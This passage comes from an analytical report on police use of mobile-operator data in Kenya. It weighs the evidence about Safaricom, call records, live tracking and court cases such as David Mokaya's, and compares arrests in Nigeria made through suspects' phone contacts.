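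The company demonstrated the prototype to the reporters by connecting it to Safaricom's database, so the tool worked well enough to show on operator data. The reporters do not say whether it connected to the live customer database, a copy or a small extract. If it was the live database, a supplier's staff exposed Kenyan subscribers' movements to outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with Safaricom's later assurance that the system involved "no third-party access".

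This evidence does not show that Kenyan police ever used "Find my Friends". No officer in the investigation describes using it, no case in the article began with one of its suggestions, and the reporters cite no contract for it. Neural Technologies could have finished or dropped the tool in the more than six years between the prototype and the article, and the company did not answer the reporters' questions.

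It is also unclear whether the prototype used machine learning. Nation calls it "predictive profiling" and compares it with software that at least 14 British police forces have used to forecast crime hotspots. Those systems predict places, while "Find my Friends" picked out people who moved together, which does not require machine learning. A digital-rights lawyer at the campaign group Access Now argued that Britain should extend its export controls to cover such software.

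### Later accounts and what they share

Two documentaries, an Amnesty report, a newspaper explainer and a research paper have covered the same subject since 2024. Several of them draw on the same people, so they are not five independent confirmations.

Both main investigations almost certainly quote the same interview. Nation quotes a serving officer of the Recce Company, a paramilitary police unit, who talks about tracking people through Safaricom and about a sensor that brings a team to within ten metres of its target. Seven years earlier, Privacy International quoted a former officer of the same unit in nearly identical words, including the ten metres and the men getting out to cordon off the area. In that longer version, the machine with the sensor belongs to the intelligence service, whose officers "mount the machine in the car". The ten-metre figure is therefore evidence about the intelligence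 service's equipment, not Safaricom's network.

Shabibi and Lauterbach also wrote Nation's 2025 explainer, *Your phone and surveillance*. Shabibi's paper, published in September 2026 through the Disruption Network Institute in Berlin, draws on his own published and unpublished journalism. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental organisation, was the publishing partner, and one of its staff peer-reviewed the paper. The commission had by then been in open dispute with Safaricom for almost two years. The paper's statements about Neural Technologies and Safaricom therefore repeat the 2024 findings and do not corroborate them, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

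The paper covers several techniques beyond "Find my Friends", including link analysis and the *proximity alarm*. In the explainer's account of the alarm, an operator's software draws a boundary around a sensitive site, police flag a phone or SIM, and the system alerts them when the flagged phone comes near. Border monitoring can apply the same idea to a region, so that the software watches every phone that appears on the masts there. An alarm on one flagged number affects one suspect, but a boundary around a border district takes in traders and herders who cross it every week. Shabibi argues that ethnic Somali and Muslim communities on Kenya's border and coast bear the brunt of such suspicion.

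His evidence that these products exist is stronger than his evidence that Kenyan police use them. The explainer lists proximity alarms among the technologies "available to telcos". The paper's abstract describes companies "offering" the predictive identification of suspects and the monitoring of borders and migration. It also states that border populations live under blanket, geo-fenced surveillance, but the paper covers other countries too, so this general statement does not show that a Kenyan system is running.

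Shabibi also argues more broadly that human rights groups have focused too much on spyware, which he calls extremely rare, when police can learn most of what they want from the phone network. His point about the network is persuasive, because an operator's records cover every customer and police can read them without touching anyone's phone. His case against focusing on spyware looks weaker after an incident that Nation's *How the DCI spies on your phone* reported in September 2025. Researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found FlexiSPY, a commercially available spyware product, on a Kenyan filmmaker's phone, and their analysis dated the installation to a day when police had the phone.

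The same article includes reporting that seems separate from Shabibi's. It describes a squad at DCI headquarters that, during the protests of 2024 and 2025, monitored critics on social media, located them through their phones and abducted them in hired vehicles. The article does not establish whether the locations came from an operator, the state's own devices or another source. It also reports that the head of the police told the Senate the Communications Authority had helped track down a man in connection with posts about a senior officer, but the Authority replied that it has no real-time access to subscribers' locations. In response to the article, the DCI said it operates within the law.

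The two documentaries are harder to weigh. Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, released *Invisible Eyes* in November 2025. In Amnesty International Kenya's *Stop Spying on Us*, the office's director says the film alleges that telecom companies, notably Safaricom, had a part in the surveillance of activists, and that it builds on research by KICTANet and ARTICLE 19, two groups that work on digital rights and free expression. The same week, Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) reported that human rights defenders believed Safaricom had helped covert police units to track them. The activists are in a poor position to know how they were found, since an informer, a social media post or a colleague's seized phone could also have led police to them.

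Al Jazeera's *The Listening Post* broadcast its film on 25 May 2026, according to the Kenyan entertainment site Ghafla (2026), which summarises it as showing that the state had sharply increased its eavesdropping since the 2024 protests. The Nairobian's *Digital surveillance* credits the film with reviving public debate. The newspaper asked Kenya's Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, about the issue, and she responded by describing the law, saying that the constitution protects privacy with exceptions such as national security. Neither outlet identifies the film's sources, so the film cannot safely be counted as new confirmation of anything about Safaricom.

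### Safaricom's reply

Two days after the investigation appeared, Safaricom (2024) issued a public statement that made these points:

- It shares no customer data unless a court order explicitly requires it to.
- A call data record "does not show any live location and movements of customers". The system generates it after a call ends, or once a text is sent or received, and only for billing.
- In July 2012 the company engaged Neural Technologies to put a fraud management system on all its business lines, including mobile money.
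- Neural Technologies works in more than 30 countries, helping telecom and utility companies to prevent fraud, with no third-party access.
- The British Standards Institute had recently certified Safaricom's privacy management under the ISO 27701 standard, after a rigorous audit.

The chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, repeated the denial when he presented the company's half-year results. According to TechCabal's *Safaricom CEO denies data sharing with government*, he argued that sharing the data of Safaricom's 36 million consumer customers, 33 million of them on M-Pesa, would bring "crisis and chaos" to the business. On 18 November lawyers for Safaricom (2024) told human rights groups that the company had demanded a retraction and an apology from the newspaper and had complained to the press regulator. They denied that Safaricom had given police the call records of people who were later abducted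 or killed, and wrote that nobody had identified a single such case. In January 2025 the lawyers for Safaricom (2025) called the allegations "no more than conjecture" and attributed them to malice or ignorance of how the company's systems work.

In The Eastleigh Voice's *Safaricom denies claims of colluding with police to breach customer privacy*, DCI director Mohamed Amin backs the company, insisting that detectives always swear an affidavit and serve a court order before an operator helps them. He adds that phone analysis contributes to only one per cent of investigations, but that figure doesn't show whether police get a court order first. A detective has since admitted to a magistrate that his unit obtained a blogger's data from Safaricom without an order, Nation reports.

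Safaricom's statement confirms much of the investigation, including the supplier, the year and the system's reach into M-Pesa, but parts of it are hard to accept as written. Call records cannot be "for purposes of billing only" if the company also releases them to police under court orders. They do show movements, since each one usually identifies a mast. TechCabal shortened the company's claim to say that call records "do not include location data", which is wrong, and customers may well have understood it the same way.

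The denial about sharing is firmer, but it leaves unclear the role of the police officers who, according to Nation and Privacy International, work inside Safaricom and run the police searches. A company could honestly believe that it shares data only under court orders while officers on its premises run searches that no court has seen. The ISO certificate doesn't resolve this, because it covers how a company organises its handling of personal data, and an auditor can approve that without checking each police search against an order. Ndegwa's argument from commercial self-interest assumes that customers would find out and could leave, but few Kenyans have a practical alternative to M-Pesa.

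Critics also complained about what Safaricom left out. In *Open letter to Safaricom PLC on alleged breaches of customers' data privacy* (2024), the Kenya Human Rights Commission and Muslims for Human Rights asked why police extract the records in cases where police are the suspects, and why some certified records showed signs of manipulation. The lawyers' reply of 18 November concentrated on the separate allegation that Safaricom had supplied victims' records to police. Their statement that nobody had named a case is doubtful, since the newspaper had described police filing a missing man's Safaricom records in court. However, the police had requested those records after he disappeared.

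In its complaint to the press regulator, Safaricom claimed that the newspaper had failed to seek its comments. Kenya Human Rights Commission's *MCK Complaints Commission must reject Safaricom's baseless complaint against the Nation* says the reporters wrote to the company four times, with eighteen pages of detailed allegations. The newspaper printed a short reply from Safaricom. The regulator accepted the complaint for a full hearing in April 2025, which did not decide who was right. Civil society groups also asked Vodacom, the South African operator in Safaricom's ownership chain, to commission an independent investigation. Vodacom's answer in July 2025 did little to address their concerns, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs call on Vodacom Group to commission an independent investigation*.

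### Can the network find a phone now?

Safaricom is correct that call records hold no live location, but this doesn't rebut the claim about tracking, because live location comes from querying the network. An operator can do this by sending the phone a signal, often called a *ping*, that makes it respond. The network records which mast picks up the response and may refine the location estimate by comparing signals at several masts.

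The 2025 explainer in Nation gives the precision of live tracking as five metres but describes no test. That figure fits a smartphone with satellite positioning switched on much better than it fits measurements from phone masts.

Airtel Kenya was selling a form of live phone location to the public more than a decade ago. It announced the service, mLocator, in September 2013, and Chenze (2013) reported it in *Airtel's mLocator service seeks to help you out during emergencies* shortly after the attack on the Westgate shopping mall. According to HumanIPO's *Airtel Kenya introduces service that locates friends and family via SMS*, a customer texted the word "find" and another Airtel number to 30100 and received that phone's location relative to landmarks. Airtel is a different company from Safaricom, it relied on an outside partner, and landmarks are a rough guide. Still, the service makes it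 hard to argue that Kenyan networks lacked the technical means to locate phones live.

The evidence on Safaricom's commercial interest in location is more ambiguous. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, relays a Business Daily report that Safaricom was looking for a supplier of a "location tracking and intelligence tool" to profile customers by where they went and how they used their phones. Safaricom presumably did not yet have a tool that met its needs. A marketing profile could also rely entirely on past records.

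Safaricom gave a fuller denial in November 2025. Its lawyers told Amnesty International that its systems "are not designed to track the live location of any subscriber" and that no such function exists. This contradicts what police officers have told reporters. Officers told Privacy International that staff inside Safaricom could track a phone live using mast data, and one said that trained civilians from the company usually did it for them. Several current and former officers told Nation much the same. Safaricom had already denied the claim in 2017.

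The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Safaricom may have no product designed to track subscribers, while its engineers may still be able to look up a phone's location when an officer asks. The lawyers' statement about what the systems are "designed" to do is consistent with this, but their claim that the function does not exist is harder to reconcile with it.

The state may also track phones itself. Privacy International's sources described a handheld device that intelligence officers used with an interface at their headquarters, which was linked to a database of live mast locations. They also described a vehicle fitted with what appeared to be an *IMSI catcher*, a machine that imitates a mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identities. Three sources said detectives had their own location devices. On this account, network data narrows the search to an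 area and the equipment in the car then locates the phone, which matches the Recce officer's story. Privacy International also concluded that the intelligence service was connected directly to the networks, without the operators seeing what it took. Bob Collymore, then Safaricom's chief executive, denied that the company had any relationship with the service over surveillance or that any of the service's officers worked there.

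If police track phones through Safaricom's engineers, the company's logs should contain a record of it. An intelligence officer told Privacy International that anyone who looks up a number in Safaricom's database must first enter a personal code. An outside auditor could compare those entries with the court orders on file, which would reveal more about lookups without orders than further interviews would. Checking live tracking would take more work because the auditor would also have to examine the network's location systems. If the intelligence service has its own connection, Safaricom's logs might not record its use.

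The dispute also matters less than either side implies, because frequent call records can come close to live tracking. The explainer estimates that people generate around sixty network events a day, counting internet connections, or one every sixteen minutes if spread evenly over sixteen waking hours. Real activity comes in bursts, and Safaricom's statement mentions only calls and texts, so a police search might return far fewer points. But an officer with instant access to a heavy phone user's records could follow her movements across Nairobi with a short delay, without anyone pinging her phone.

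### How far each claim goes

In the table below, "deployed" means good evidence shows the capability in real use, and "prototype" means a developer had built it or was building it. "Alleged" means people with relevant knowledge say it is used, but others dispute this or nobody has confirmed it. "Possible" means the data and technology would allow it, but no source shows it operating in Kenya.

| Capability | Grade | Source |
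|---|---|---|
| Police searches of Safaricom call records | Deployed | Nation, Privacy International; Safaricom confirms release under court orders |
| Routine searches without a court order | Alleged | Officers and Safaricom staff in Nation and Privacy International; Safaricom and the DCI deny it |
| Mobile-money records in the same search interface | Alleged | Privacy International |
| Safaricom's own fraud and money-laundering analysis of M-Pesa | Deployed | Neural Technologies; Safaricom confirms the fraud system |
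| Browser portal for officers in the field | Prototype | Cheatham in Nation |
| "Find my Friends": mapping a target and proposing associates | Prototype | Harris and the demonstration in Nation |
| Live location through Safaricom's network | Alleged | Officers in Privacy International and Nation; Safaricom denies it |
| Live location through the state's own devices | Alleged | Privacy International |
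| Police link analysis across Safaricom's customers | Possible | Shabibi; Nation reports police interest in 2016 |
| Proximity alarms around sensitive sites | Possible | Nation, Shabibi |
| Border monitoring by phone | Possible | Shabibi |
| Machine learning that scores customers as suspects | Possible | Shabibi, on tools for sale |

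## Court testimony and call records in Kenyan criminal and disappearance cases

Safaricom said publicly that it released customer data only under court orders. Two weeks later, on 14 November 2024, a senior police officer wrote to the company asking for a student's records, and Safaricom supplied them without an order. A detective and a Safaricom employee admitted this in court when questioned by defence lawyers. Their testimony is much stronger evidence than the interviews journalists had relied on until then.

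### The case against David Mokaya

David Mokaya was a finance student at Moi University in Eldoret. On 13 November 2024, the X account @bozgabi posted an image of a military escort and a coffin draped in the Kenyan flag. The caption mentioned "President Ruto", and prosecutors argued that the post was meant to convince people that President William Ruto had died.

The letter went to Safaricom the next day. Nation's *Safaricom gave student's data to police without court orders* identifies the letter's author as Michael Sang, a senior police officer. In *Safaricom Admits to Releasing Student's Data Without Court Order, Court Hears*, Amber (2025) reports the testimony of Daniel Khamisi, from Safaricom's security department, about the company's response. The police had asked for call data records on four numbers linked to Mokaya, and Safaricom's report covered 15 October to 13 November. It included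 a text that arrived at 4:24 p.m. and a 270-second call on the day of the post. The handset's serial code, or IMEI, placed the phone in the Annex area of Eldoret.

On 15 November detectives travelled to Eldoret. Chief Inspector Bosco Kisau, of the Serious Crimes Unit at DCI headquarters, testified that his superiors sent them there because the operator had given the suspect's location. The detectives arrested Mokaya at Annex, opposite the university, seized his phone and laptop, and took him to Nairobi for questioning. Prosecutors brought him to court on 18 November on a charge of publishing false information.

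The records that Khamisi described ended the day before the police wrote their letter, so they contained no live location. Past records were probably enough to find a student who lived near his campus. Lawyers have since said that police used "triangulation data" to trace him, but in press reports of their testimony, neither witness described a live query. Mokaya's case therefore shows that police obtained past records without an order, but police access to live location through Safaricom's network remains an allegation.

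Under cross-examination, Kisau said he did not know of any High Court ruling requiring operators to see a court order before releasing subscriber details. He admitted that the police had obtained a warrant for the devices only after seizing them, though he defended the seizure as lawful. He also conceded that the post contained no picture of the president and that he could not say where it had been published.

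### What the magistrate held

Magistrate Caroline Nyaguthi acquitted Mokaya on 19 February 2026 because prosecutors had not proved that he wrote or uploaded the post. Nation reports that Mokaya allegedly shared the account with three other people, none of whom the prosecution called. The location police had used to find Mokaya also weakened their case, because the charge placed the offence in Nairobi although he was in Eldoret.

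A forensic analyst had extracted 1.2 gigabytes of data from the Samsung phone. According to Tech-ish's *Milimani Court Acquits Student in Cybercrime Case* (2026), the data linked the phone to the X account, but the analyst conceded that it could not prove who had written the post. An operator's records likewise cannot prove who was using a phone.

Nyaguthi also held that the examination of the devices was illegal, because investigators claimed to have court orders for the search but never produced them (Walter, 2026, *Free at last! Student charged for sharing image of ‘Ruto’s funeral procession’*). In Nation's paraphrase, she added that police had "failed miserably" in their duty by getting evidence from Safaricom without court orders. Walter's report and Capital FM's *Lawyer to sue Safaricom for Sh200mn after court acquits student* (2026) mention only her criticism of the device search.

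Others have attributed more to the judgment. Mokaya's lawyer, Danstan Omari, called it a landmark and argued that any disclosure of a customer's location or personal data without an order is unconstitutional. HapaKenya reports that the court found police had used triangulation to trace Mokaya to a private residence and had held him incommunicado. But its article is about a later petition by the Law Society of Kenya, the lawyers' professional body, and may be repeating the society's reading of the judgment. Safaricom was not on trial, and none of these reports says that Nyaguthi found the company had broken the law.

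The judgment is also a weak precedent. A magistrate's decision does not bind other courts, and because the prosecution failed to prove authorship, Mokaya would probably have gone free even if the police had obtained an order.

In the case of three men accused over the 2019 attack on the DusitD2 hotel complex in Nairobi, Justice Dorah Chepkwony of the High Court at Kiambu ruled in September 2024 that prosecutors could use phone evidence police had obtained without a warrant. The trial court had excluded it. She relied on the exceptional nature of terrorism and the threat to national security, according to a case summary by MZIZI Africa. Prosecutors also argued that the accused had handed over their phones and passwords voluntarily. The Star (2024) describes the evidence as a forensic examination of the men's phones, while Muthoni (2024), in *Court admits evidence obtained without orders in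 DusitD2 terror attack trial*, describes it as data from 177 SIM cards.

The two outcomes are compatible because Kenya's constitution excludes evidence obtained in breach of rights only when using it would make the trial unfair or otherwise harm the administration of justice. A court can accept that police broke the rules and still admit the evidence. Detectives who don't go to a magistrate first therefore risk less in a terrorism case than in a case about a social media post.

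Mokaya was charged under section 22(1) of the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, according to The Standard. *Publishing false statements is not a crime* (Walter, 2026) reports that on 6 March 2026, fifteen days after his acquittal, the Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23, which made it a crime to publish false information. The judges found the sections so broad that they were likely to catch innocent people. If the police had been required to get an order, a magistrate could have considered whether a post like the one in this case justified the search before they saw any records.

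### The two petitions against Safaricom

After the acquittal, Mokaya's lawyers demanded Sh200 million from Safaricom, then applied to the High Court in an application dated 23 February 2026. Justice Bahati Mwamuye issued a conservatory order, which temporarily protects rights until the court decides the case. It binds Safaricom, the respondent, and the interested parties (the DCI, the Director of Public Prosecutions and the Attorney General).

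The order is narrower than some coverage suggested. allAfrica reported that it barred the police and others from "accessing or disclosing" Mokaya's data without his approval. The text that Law and Power Kenya reproduces in *High Court restrains Safaricom from sharing David Mokaya’s data without authority* (2026) forbids them to pass his data to any "unauthorized" person. It permits disclosure with his written consent, under a valid court order, or under "an express provision of a written law". Safaricom could use that last exception to argue that some statute entitled it to answer the police letter, which may be the central legal question in the case. The quoted text does not require the DCI to return or delete the month of records it already holds.

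The Law Society's petition, which reached the High Court by early March 2026, is much wider. HapaKenya reports that it names 17 respondents, with Safaricom first, and 26 interested parties. The society alleges that Safaricom gave protesters' data to detectives without court orders during 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors then relied on it. *Petition filed over misuse of protesters’ data by government and telcos* (Walter, 2026) reports that the society also accuses two regulators, the Communications Authority and the ODPC, of failing to stop this. The petition also names Kenya Power, the electricity company, on the theory that its systems or agents may have helped reveal where protesters lived.

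HapaKenya lists what the Law Society wants from the court:

- a compensation fund, run by the Victim Protection Board, for everyone whose data Safaricom shared illegally
- a court-supervised audit of every request the DCI made to Safaricom between June 2024 and December 2025
- an apology from Safaricom and the police, printed in national newspapers for 14 consecutive days
- the withdrawal of charges against protesters whom police arrested using such data, and the destruction of the digital evidence

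It also seeks punitive damages in proportion to Safaricom's annual turnover, citing a $46.9 million fine on the American operator Verizon.

The audit would add most to public knowledge. Mokaya's trial established that one request was made without an order, and an audit covering 19 months could count the rest. It would also be fair to Safaricom, which would gain most from a finding that nearly every request came with an order.

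Safaricom has asked the High Court to halt the Law Society's case, at least against the company, until the court decides Mokaya's. According to *Safaricom seeks to halt proceedings in data sharing case by LSK* (Walter, 2026), the company argues that the two cases would duplicate witnesses and evidence and could produce conflicting judgments, and that a ruling on Mokaya will settle or greatly narrow the remaining questions. This argument has some force because the Law Society relies heavily on what happened to Mokaya. But a ruling about one customer cannot show how many others were affected, and a pause would also delay the audit. In the suit that won damages for 11 customers in 2026, the High Court rejected Safaricom's argument that parallel proceedings made the petition an abuse of process, according to CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. That ruling may not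 help the Law Society much, because Safaricom is now asking for a pause, which is a more modest request than dismissal.

John Ohaga, counsel for the respondents in Mokaya's case, had earlier proposed joining the two suits, and Omari opposed it. *Court extend orders stopping sharing of David Mokaya's personal data* (Walter, 2026) reports that at the same hearing, on 30 March, Mwamuye extended the conservatory order until he decides the case. Both suits were due back in court on 9 April 2026. By early December the Kenyan press had reported no judgment in either suit and no decision on Safaricom's application, so the order protecting Mokaya's data presumably still stands.

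### Records that could expose officials

Call records can also be evidence against the state. If police officers abduct a man, his phone and theirs may use the same masts, and any calls that set up the meeting will appear in both sets of records. Families need this evidence because a relative who asks the High Court to make the state produce a missing person must first show that the state probably has him. In June 2026 Justice Martin Muya dismissed such an application by the mother of Mwenda Mbijiwe, a missing security analyst. He reasoned that proving a disappearance does not establish state custody, according to *Court Rejects Application to Compel State to Present Missing Mwenda Mbijiwe* (Olage, 2026).

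The officers who retrieve the records at Safaricom are colleagues of those under suspicion. Nation's 2024 investigation found that, in four court cases, Safaricom had released records that forensic experts said showed signs of falsification.

Trevor Ndwiga was on bond, facing terrorism-related charges, when he disappeared on 4 September 2021. His mother suspected that anti-terror police had taken him, and his lawyer asked the High Court to establish where he was. Police filed his phone records in court with a Safaricom stamp dated 3 February 2022. Five days later the court ordered Safaricom to produce his call and mast records for the whole of September 2021. Safaricom certified both sets of records, which covered the same line and period, but one placed the phone on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi.

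At least one of the two sets must be wrong. A phone heading for Somalia suggests a terrorism suspect who jumped bail, while a phone in Nairobi fits his mother's fear much better. The error could be innocent, for example if one extraction matched mast codes to an outdated list of sites. Safaricom could have checked that by running both extractions again, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions about the inconsistencies.

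The records in the case of Samuel Dong Luk and Idri Aggrey have a different fault. The two men, South Sudanese critics of their government who lived in Nairobi, were abducted by unknown people on 23 and 24 January 2017. A United Nations panel of experts concluded that South Sudanese intelligence had taken them to Juba, probably with help from Kenyan intelligence, and had very probably executed them. Safaricom gave the court records for Dong's line and that of the man who was then the main suspect. Many calls and texts from around the time of the disappearance had no mast number, so nobody could tell where either phone had been.

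Eight other events, between about 7 p.m. on the evening Dong disappeared and 10 a.m. the next day, had mast numbers, but the reporters could not match them to real masts, even after searching two public databases and having an engineer check Safaricom's live system. Two British experts who analyse such records for courts examined the gaps. One could think of no system fault that would cause them and suspected that the records had been edited.

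The missing fields are harder to explain innocently than the unmatched mast numbers. Public mast databases are incomplete, and an operator may have renumbered or retired a mast in the years between the abduction and the check. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence for eight numbers to fail to match in the hours that mattered. The consumer federation COFEK objected that the newspaper had not established whether operators control the data after handing it over, which is a reasonable question about who changed the records, if anyone did. But Safaricom certified these records as authentic, so if someone altered them later, the company could show it by comparing the court's copy with its own.

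Court-ordered records have also provided evidence against a police officer. K24 Digital's *Safaricom presents Murangiri’s phone call data in Rex Masai’s case* (2025) reports the testimony of Zachary Mburu, Safaricom's law enforcement liaison manager, about the death of Rex Masai, who was shot during the June 2024 protests. Under a court order, Mburu produced records for several numbers, two registered to a corporal accused of the shooting. Masts in central Nairobi had served one of the corporal's phones on the evening of 20 June, but thousands of phones were in the area at the time. The corporal had said he no longer used that number, and Mburu would not say whether someone else could have been using it. The Star (2025) reports that a firearms expert could not match the bullet fragment to the guns he had received.

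After the blogger Albert Ojwang died in police custody in June 2025, the Independent Policing Oversight Authority, which investigates police misconduct, asked a court for records of 17 phone numbers. According to Kenya Insights' *Safaricom dragged to court in Ojwang's death probe* (2025), the authority wanted subscriber details, call records and travel patterns from 5 a.m. on 4 June to midnight on 8 June, plus a certificate that would make the records admissible as evidence. Safaricom's chief executive denied any contact with a security agency over Ojwang's arrest. The authority went to court for less than five days of records, whereas detectives had obtained 30 days of a student's records by letter.

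### The 90-day statement

Jimmy Mutava, a businessman from Mlolongo, near Nairobi, disappeared on the night of 27 July 2026. Francis (2026) reports in *Mlolongo family demands answers as businessman abducted after meeting senior police officer* that a security camera recorded armed men forcing him into a vehicle. He had reportedly just met a senior police officer who had phoned to arrange the meeting. Tongola (2026) reports in *DCI takes over probe into abduction of Mlolongo businessman Jimmy Mutava* that detectives from the DCI's Anti-Abduction Unit had taken over the case by 2 August. On 19 August a judge in Machakos, unhappy that he had seen no progress report, summoned the head of the unit (Muia, 2026, *High Court summons Anti-Abduction Unit boss over missing businessman*).

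Safaricom has since told the High Court that it keeps call data for only 90 days, according to *Safaricom Says Old Call Records Are Gone* (Diarra, 5 December 2026). If the company deletes on that schedule, the records from the night of the abduction expired on 25 October. They were only 23 days old when the judge summoned the head of the unit, so detectives had ample time to secure them. The 90-day limit matters little if they did, but if they did not, the court could reasonably ask why. The next hearing is in January.

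The statement is hard to reconcile with Nation's finding that Safaricom had told courts it no longer held old data when it still did. The dates in the other cases allow a rough check.

| Case | Period of the records | When the records or request appeared | Age of the newest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokaya | 15 October–13 November 2024 | Police letter, 14 November 2024 | 1 day |
| Ojwang | 4–8 June 2025 | Application reported 14 June 2025 | 6 days |
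| Ndwiga, first set | September 2021 | Safaricom stamp, 3 February 2022 | 126 days |
| Ndwiga, second set | September 2021 | Court order, 8 February 2022 | 131 days |
| Masai | June 2024 | Testimony, 15 September 2025 | 452 days |

Mokaya's and Ojwang's records were too recent to test a 90-day limit. Masai's do not contradict it, because Safaricom may have extracted them soon after he died and produced them in court much later. Ndwiga's do contradict it, because his newest records were already 131 days old when the court made its order. The records of Mutava's last evening were the same age when Diarra's article appeared.

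Possible explanations are that Safaricom has shortened its retention period since 2022 or that police had Ndwiga's records copied while they were still recent. The company might also delete records from its quick search system after 90 days but keep them in an archive, in which case the statement to the High Court would be misleading. Safaricom's written retention schedule and deletion logs should settle the matter, and a judge can order the company to produce both.

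A firm 90-day limit on keeping records would protect most customers' privacy by stopping the police from searching years of their movements. It would harm families of the disappeared, who may need months to find a lawyer and persuade a court. A judge can reduce that harm by ordering the operator, in the first days of a case, to preserve the relevant records.

### Records from the network and data from a seized phone

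Phone extraction and operator records are different kinds of surveillance, though press coverage often treats them as one. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) is about extraction. DCI officers arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, at his home on 19 July 2025 and seized his devices. The researchers later found traces of tools made by Cellebrite, an Israeli company, on his Samsung phone. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they have high confidence that someone used the tools on about 20 and 21 July, while the police had the phone. The traces do not show how much the police copied.

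| | Operator's records | Seized phone |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Numbers, times, durations, masts, handset codes | Potentially everything on the phone, including messages, files, passwords and financial information |
| Help in finding a suspect | Yes | None until police have the phone |
| What the owner knows | Usually nothing, unless the records come up in court | That police took the phone |
| How an outsider can check | Only with the operator's logs | By examining the phone once police return it |

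Mwangi's case provides no evidence about Safaricom. In Mokaya's case, operator records led detectives to Eldoret, and Cellebrite tools were then used to read his phone. A court order to an operator would not control the search of a handset, which needs its own warrant.

### From call lists to analysis

At the Kenyan trial over the murder of George Muchai, a member of parliament shot dead in Nairobi in 2015, a specialist in communications data presented link analysis in the form of a matrix of calls between the accused, drawn from Safaricom and Airtel records. The Eastleigh Voice's *Phone records uncover web of communication among suspects in Muchai murder trial* reports that one pair exchanged 193 calls on the night of the killing, 150 of them made by one person. That would be about one call every four minutes for twelve hours, so the count may cover a longer period.

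Kenyan police therefore use link analysis, at least in this form. The analyst only counted calls among people the police already suspected. No witness in these cases described a search of all Safaricom's customers for unknown associates, which would be a far greater step.

Court cases are a poor guide to how often police obtain records without an order. Mokaya's defence lawyers raised the issue, but the operator's witness does not testify when a defendant pleads guilty, and there is no trial when police abduct someone and release them without charge. News coverage overrepresents requests made without an order, because a request with a proper order is not news. One proven case is therefore compatible with an occasional lapse or with thousands of letters a year without an order.

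Trials may also fail to reveal automated analysis done before the formal investigation. If software suggested a suspect, detectives could request that person's records in the ordinary way and show the court only those. In Mokaya's case, the police had his four numbers within a day of the post. Published accounts of the trial do not explain how they got from the X handle to those numbers, the step where analytic software would have been most useful. The account was reportedly used for marketing, so it may have displayed a contact number.

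## Case reports from Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania

Kenyan detectives used David Mokaya's call records to find him. Nigerian journalists and activists say police use call records to find someone a suspect talks to, then detain that person and make them help with the arrest. South African police get the same kind of records in very large numbers, with a magistrate's signature. In Tanzania, included here as a contrast, company emails show that an operator sent a politician's location to the state.

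### Nigeria: arrests through a suspect's contacts

*How Nigeria's police used telecom surveillance to lure and arrest journalists* (2020), a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press-freedom group, includes the account of Samuel Ogundipe and Azeezat Adedigba, two reporters at the newspaper Premium Times who often talked by phone. In August 2018 Ogundipe published an article about a communication between Nigeria's police chief and its vice president. Days later police called Adedigba in for questioning about several serious crimes, used her phone to summon Ogundipe, and then dropped the matter against her. Ogundipe later faced charges of theft and possession of police documents. Both reporters said officers had shown them call records that police claimed to have obtained from their operators, 9mobile and MTN.

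CPJ found the same method in two other cases. In 2019 police were looking for the publisher of the website News Digest and a freelance reporter over an article about a factory. They made a Lagos journalist from an unrelated news agency summon a colleague, then used him to reach the website's developer. They mistook the developer for the publisher, held him for five nights, drove him more than 1,200 kilometres and threatened to keep him in detention unless he led them to the real publisher. In 2017 police lured a man to a hotel with a call about a parcel. He did not know the publisher they were after, Tega Oghenedoro, but they reached Oghenedoro through him and a second man.

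The evidence is strongest in Ogundipe's case because he and Adedigba saw the records. In the other cases, witnesses only heard officers say they had records, and police might say so to protect an informer. But people arrested in several cities over unrelated articles described the same steps. The national police spokesman did not answer CPJ's calls, and four operators did not answer its questions. A police spokesman in Kwara State would not discuss the News Digest case, but said officers trace suspects, usually kidnappers, through registered SIMs and have their own tracking equipment.

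CPJ reads Nigerian regulations as letting a senior police officer approve a request for call data without a judge. A 2011 regulation gives police similar access to SIM registration records, which include fingerprints and photographs. According to CPJ, a Nigerian NGO sued the telecom regulator over warrantless access, arguing that it breaches the constitutional right to privacy. Two Nigerian lawyers have since told a reporter that police need a court order to track a phone. The lawyers rely on constitutional protections and CPJ was describing the regulations, so the disagreement is partly about which of the two prevails.

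Identifying the owner of a Nigerian SIM has also become easier. In December 2020 the regulator told operators to link every SIM to its owner's National Identification Number (NIN), an eleven-digit number tied to a state record of the person's fingerprints and photograph. In April 2022 operators began blocking outgoing calls from lines without a linked NIN. Under the older rules each SIM was registered separately, but a person's NIN is the same for all their SIMs, so an investigator who could search by NIN would find a suspect's other lines, including those on other networks. Such a search could recognise someone who has changed numbers, a task for which Creţu and colleagues needed a neural network. None of the people arrested in these cases mentions the NIN, so its use in tracing them is possible but not shown.

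### Newer Nigerian arrests and the COBWEB system

*Surveillance by proxy*, Akewushola's 2026 report for the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, covers three later arrests. Police detained Juwon Sanyaolu in Lagos the day before a protest he was organising in June 2024. He says officers told him they had identified the number he called most, arrested the friend who used it and got his location from the friend.

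Daniel Akande, another protest organiser, says police tracked his phone and detained at least four people before arresting him in September 2024. One was a former driver who had met Akande again by chance a few days earlier and did not know where he lived. Another had printed his banners. A student had phoned to thank him for unrelated help. The fourth, an official of his church, had answered a call about a parcel, the same trick police reportedly used in 2017. Akande says some of them spent up to five days in custody.

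The most recent case is the arrest of Friday Alefia, who publishes Naija News Today and had accused a member of parliament of misconduct, which the politician denied. After a series of suspicious calls, Alefia took out his SIM cards, relied on Wi-Fi and for a time changed hotels every night, but the records of his earlier calls remained. He says officers told him they had looked for frequent contacts who were near him, rejected his pastor because the church's WhatsApp group might warn him, and chose the caretaker of his building. The caretaker led six officers to his flat on 23 September 2025. Alefia spent 86 days in detention and faces charges under the Cybercrimes Act.

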